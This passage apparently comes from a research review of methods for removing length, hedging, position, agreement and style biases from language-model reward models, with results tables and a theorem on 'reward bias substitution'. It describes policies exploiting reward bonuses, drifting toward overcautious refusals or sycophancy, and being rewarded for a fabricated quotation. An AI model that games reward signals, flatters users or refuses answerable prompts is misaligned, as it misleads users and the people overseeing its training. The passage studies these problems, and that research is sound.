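The length head matters during training, even though nobody uses its score afterwards. When longer responses win more often, a length bonus lowers the loss. The length head can supply that bonus, so the quality head can learn what else distinguishes the responses.

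A quality head can have zero correlation with length and still depend on it. For example, it could score medium-length answers highest and penalise both short and long ones. The correlation over a batch with many prompts can also be zero while length still affects scores within each prompt. The method also requires a numerical measure of the unwanted feature. Software can count words, but measuring misplaced agreement requires knowing whether the user is right.

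### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues edit a trained reward model instead. To find the direction that represents length, they take the last hidden state for verbose and concise correct solutions to the same problems, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction $p$. They then remove that direction from every hidden state:

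$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the hidden state's entire component along $p$. Several features are removed by first making their directions perpendicular to each other and then subtracting the component along each.

For a linear head, this is the same as editing the head's weights:

$$w^{\top}h' = \big(w - \alpha\,(p^{\top}w)\,p\big)^{\top}h$$

The repair therefore does nothing if the head gives the direction no weight, and can do harm if the direction also carries useful information. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for correctness and one for length, and the head's weights are 1 and 0.5. If the estimated direction $p$ is (0, 1), the new weights are 1 and 0, as intended. If $p$ is (0.6, 0.8), because the verbose examples were also more often correct, the new weights are 0.4 and −0.3. The head now gives correctness less weight and penalises length.

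In practice the method worked well for length and hedging. The table shows how the reward models' accuracy changes when the correct answer becomes verbose or hedged, before and after the repair:

| Reward model | Verbose, before | Verbose, after | Hedged, before | Hedged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | +0.8 | −9.4 points | +3.6 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | −27.1 | −0.8 |
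| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | −30.6 | +1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | −23.1 | −1.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | −22.6 | −0.5 |

The same procedure reduced both DeBERTa's bonus for verbose solutions and the newer models' penalty for them. However, the Llama-based Skywork model barely improved, and its change was not statistically significant.

Removing the hedging direction also revealed a useful link between the models' preference for direct answers and whether they had ranked the underlying answers correctly. Before the removal, the Skywork models preferred direct answers almost regardless of whether their ranking was correct. Afterwards, all five models preferred the direct version of a correct answer 59% to 72% of the time when they had ranked the answers correctly, and 33% to 48% of the time when they had ranked them wrongly, on average over the four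 datasets. The removal went somewhat too far, because a direct correct answer should beat a hedged one nearly every time, and it now loses in roughly a third of cases.

The removal strength $\alpha$ also matters. With the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, full removal raised the correlation between the favoured label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model. For the Llama-based Skywork model, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. The direction evidently contained useful information about confidence as well as a bias.

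The results for position were mixed. On school mathematics, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. The Llama-based Skywork model's standard deviation stayed at about 7.7 points, and its preference for the first option in free text fell only from 24.3 points to 19.1.

Removing length, position and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers tested only whether the loss was below 5 points. The top five models on the leaderboard are separated by about that much, so a loss small enough to pass the test could still matter to a developer choosing between them. The scale of the scores sometimes changed far more than the ranking. In one Skywork model, removing hedging shrank the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2. Under PPO with the same β, the KL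 penalty would then be almost four times as strong relative to the gaps.

Best-of-N gives a more practical comparison. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, first without a repair, then with each of the two corrections for length:

| Reward model | Length correlation: none | Regression | Projection | Correct maths answers: none | Regression | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
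| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |

Projection brought all the within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval closer to zero, but it improved the choice of mathematics answers only for DeBERTa, the weakest model. On AlpacaEval, a judge that adjusts for length preferred the responses chosen after projection for four of the five models, by 1.5 to 4.4 points over an even split, and preferred the original choices for the Allen Institute's model. The researchers built a new length direction from AlpacaEval responses instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so a single direction may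 not suit every kind of prompt.

### Agreement and model style

Removing the direction for agreement failed because it reduced the models' use of right suggestions more than wrong ones. Fein and colleagues estimated this direction from responses that accept or reject an answer suggested by the user. After the removal, the Allen Institute's model followed wrong suggestions almost as often as before (50% instead of 52%, as a simple average over the four datasets), but right suggestions corrected its own mistakes only 28% of the time, down from 82%. The Qwen-based 8B Skywork model followed fewer wrong suggestions, 18% instead of 26%, but its rate for right suggestions fell from 44% to 26%.

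To see why, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the hidden states. They scored each classifier by how often it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing scores 50%. Classifiers separating verbose from concise solutions scored 84% on DeBERTa and almost 100% on the other four models. After the researchers removed the direction each classifier had found, new classifiers scored only 51% to 66% on four of the five models. On the smallest Skywork model, the new classifier still scored 77%, so that model apparently represents length along more than one direction.

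Agreement with a right suggestion was much harder to distinguish from agreement with a wrong one, with figures between 49% and 77%. Both kinds apparently share a direction, so removing it removes useful corrections along with mistakes. To separate them, a reward model would need to combine agreement with its own estimate of whether the answer is right, and subtracting a fixed direction can't do that.

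It is less clear whether model style can be removed. Fein and colleagues argue that no simple projection can remove it, because it mixes with content and depends on the prompt, but they don't report trying one. Their classifiers scored 66% to 85% at detecting style, and 53% to 62% after they removed one direction. The scores for position in DeBERTa and the Llama-based Skywork model were similar, at about 65% before and 52% after, and projection sharply reduced DeBERTa's position preference. So the classifier results don't rule out projection as a partial fix for style.

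These tests show which features a linear classifier can read, but they don't show which ones affect the score, because a hidden state can represent length almost perfectly while the head gives it no weight. Removing the length and hedging directions changes the scores as predicted, which is better evidence that both features enter the score roughly linearly.

### Finer features

Removing a single direction may be too coarse for formatting, which includes lists, headings and bold text. *SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features from a very large set. Each feature is active only on some texts, so a developer can suppress the features that respond to style without retraining the reward model or changing most other hidden states.

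*Patterning in Practice*, by Wang and colleagues, reports SteerRM's results for a Llama-based reward model on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose by 10.3 points on the Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and fell by 5.5 points on the Easy pairs, where the correct answer does. It fell by only 0.2 points when the styles matched. Formatting therefore seems to be encoded in features that SteerRM can suppress without making the model much worse at detecting errors. The gain on Hard pairs reached 13.2 points when SteerRM selected its features using RM-Bench samples, but those samples came from the benchmark used for testing.

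### Changing the training pairs

If reward models learn unwanted features from their labels, better labels should help. Skywork-Reward-V2 describes a two-stage process for building preference data. People first verified the preferences in a smaller set, and language models guided by those judgements then checked far more pairs.

The resulting models handle misleading style well but penalise verbose correct answers and hedging, so curation did not remove every unwanted feature. Many decisions changed at once, so outsiders can't easily tell which effect each one had.

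Other methods change how much each pair influences training. Tie training and NormBT are two examples, and patterning is a third, which Wang and colleagues applied to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model. They first train the model normally, then sample many slightly different sets of weights near the trained ones. For each sample they record the loss on every training pair and on each part of RM-Bench. If a pair's loss and the Hard loss tend to rise and fall together, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The *susceptibility* expresses this as a covariance across the samples:

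$$\chi_{ij} = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the loss on part $i$ of the benchmark, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should reduce that benchmark loss. The researchers choose a target, solve for the pair weights that should come closest to it, and train a new model with those weights.

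Their simplest target asks for a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard. A finer target treats five kinds of prompt separately:

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, simple target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, finer target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

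With the simple target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The loss on Easy is part of the intended effect, because a model that gives style less weight must misrank some of the pairs that style used to help it rank correctly.

In log-odds calculated from the accuracies, the average contribution of style fell by about two-thirds, from 1.13 to 0.38. The contribution of correctness, measured on Normal, fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.81. The model therefore relied much less on style but became no better at recognising correct answers.

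That can still be an improvement, because policies exploit format bonuses so easily. But a smaller style bonus should prevent more errors than it causes across Easy and Hard, so the average accuracy over the two should also have risen. It only went from 65.0% to 65.1%, partly because of a side effect in one category: accuracy collapsed on safety prompts that the model should answer rather than refuse. The researchers traced most of this collapse to a small class of training pairs.

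The finer target addresses this problem and gives better evidence of improved judgement. Average accuracy on Easy and Hard rose to 67.3%, and accuracy on Normal did not fall. But accuracy fell by 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, which was not used to choose the weights. Some of the gain on RM-Bench may therefore come from fitting the weights to RM-Bench.

Pair weights calculated with the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced style preferences in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly did so in a Llama model. This suggests that the weights reflect properties of the pairs themselves and supports the view that much of the style preference comes from the data.

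### Removing one feature and strengthening another

After a repair lowers one feature's weight, training still pushes the policy toward high scores. The policy may then rely on another unwanted feature, with no improvement in the true quality of its answers. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*.

They demonstrated the problem with GRPO, the Llama-based 8B Skywork reward model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy. The reward subtracted a penalty for each token:

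$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowered a response's score by 8 points. The researchers trained four policies, with different random seeds, at each of three penalty levels. They tested the policies on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on TriviaQA's factual questions, which have no answer options. On TriviaQA, the policies also had to state their confidence.

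| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers with no apparent harm on MMLU. But at λ = 8 the policy answered far fewer open questions correctly and was slightly more confident. The chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one also fell from 72% to 65%, making the policy's confidence less informative. Training without the penalty did not cause these problems.

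Hedging is a plausible explanation. Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and this reward model already scores hedged answers much lower.

The experiment shows that a successful length penalty can do damage that the usual checks miss, but it doesn't establish that the policy replaced length with confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 of which came from lower accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the policy gained reward through its stated confidence, or whether it refused more questions. The size of the accuracy drop on TriviaQA at λ = 8 is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

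The side effect could differ in other settings. Lamparth and colleagues cite tests by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which policies trained by PPO with a similar penalty drifted towards overcautious refusals. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could favour sycophancy too, but sycophancy did not clearly change in the GRPO experiment.

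### Why fixed test data can't detect the problem

A benchmark scores a fixed set of responses, but a repair's effect on a policy depends on which features occur together in the responses the policy generates. Discouraging length improves a policy's longer answers if they are mostly padded, but if they contain careful qualifications, it removes those too. The benchmark result would be the same for both policies.

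Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simple model. Suppose the reward model adds up length, confidence and true quality, and the repair deletes length from the sum. If the three features follow a joint normal distribution in the starting policy's responses, the repair changes the averages under the best policy by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length},\text{quality})}{\beta}$$

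The covariances are those of the starting policy, so the same repair can have four different outcomes:

| The starting policy's longer answers are | Confidence after the repair | Quality after the repair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and equally confident | Same | Higher | Success |
| Worse, and less confident | Higher | Higher | Success with a side effect |
| Better, and less confident | Higher | Lower | Substitution |
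| Better, and equally confident | Same | Lower | Overcorrection |

The benchmark lacks information about how the features occur together in the policy's responses. Adding more questions or features to it wouldn't provide this information, and neither would knowing the true quality of every response in it.

The formal definition of substitution is broader than the word's usual meaning because it counts any change in another unwanted feature. In the researchers' proof, that feature becomes less common. If the sign of the covariance is reversed, the argument still holds and the feature becomes more common, which is the more worrying case in the table.

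The theorem shows that a fixed test can fail, but it doesn't establish that such tests usually fail. If the test responses come from the starting policy, researchers can estimate the outcome of training by giving high-scoring responses more weight, as long as the trained policy doesn't move towards text that the starting policy rarely produces. Benchmark accuracy also has some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models with different amounts of label noise, in which Wen and colleagues found that RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance under best-of-N and 0.61 with performance under PPO.

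Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. For five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for the methods of Huang and colleagues and of Fein and colleagues, this result comes from the survey's own re-test. Papers on twelve others reported better policies but did not track a stated set of other unwanted features. Papers on the remaining thirteen did not measure how the repair changed the quality of a policy's answers. Lamparth and Fein also led the projection study, so their own method is among those that fall short.

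### A test on the policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues propose using the reward model with and without the repair for best-of-N or a short run of PPO or GRPO, then comparing the resulting answers. A judge independent of the reward model should assess quality. Researchers should also measure unwanted features that the repair doesn't target, including length, confidence and sycophancy. The repair has succeeded if quality rises and these other features stay the same.

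Researchers should test a repair on at least two starting policies from different model families, since the same repair can help one and harm another. They should also report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the repair, to show any change of scale. If quality falls, they should try weaker versions of the repair. An improvement at partial strength means the full repair was too strong, while a loss at every strength suggests that the removed feature carried useful information.

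The test can rule out changes only in features that somebody measures, and a reward model may favour others that nobody thinks to check. Lamparth and colleagues cite an automated audit of the reward model in their experiment. The audit found 10 attributes that raised the model's scores but that a language-model judge rated unfavourably, including a fabricated quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words.
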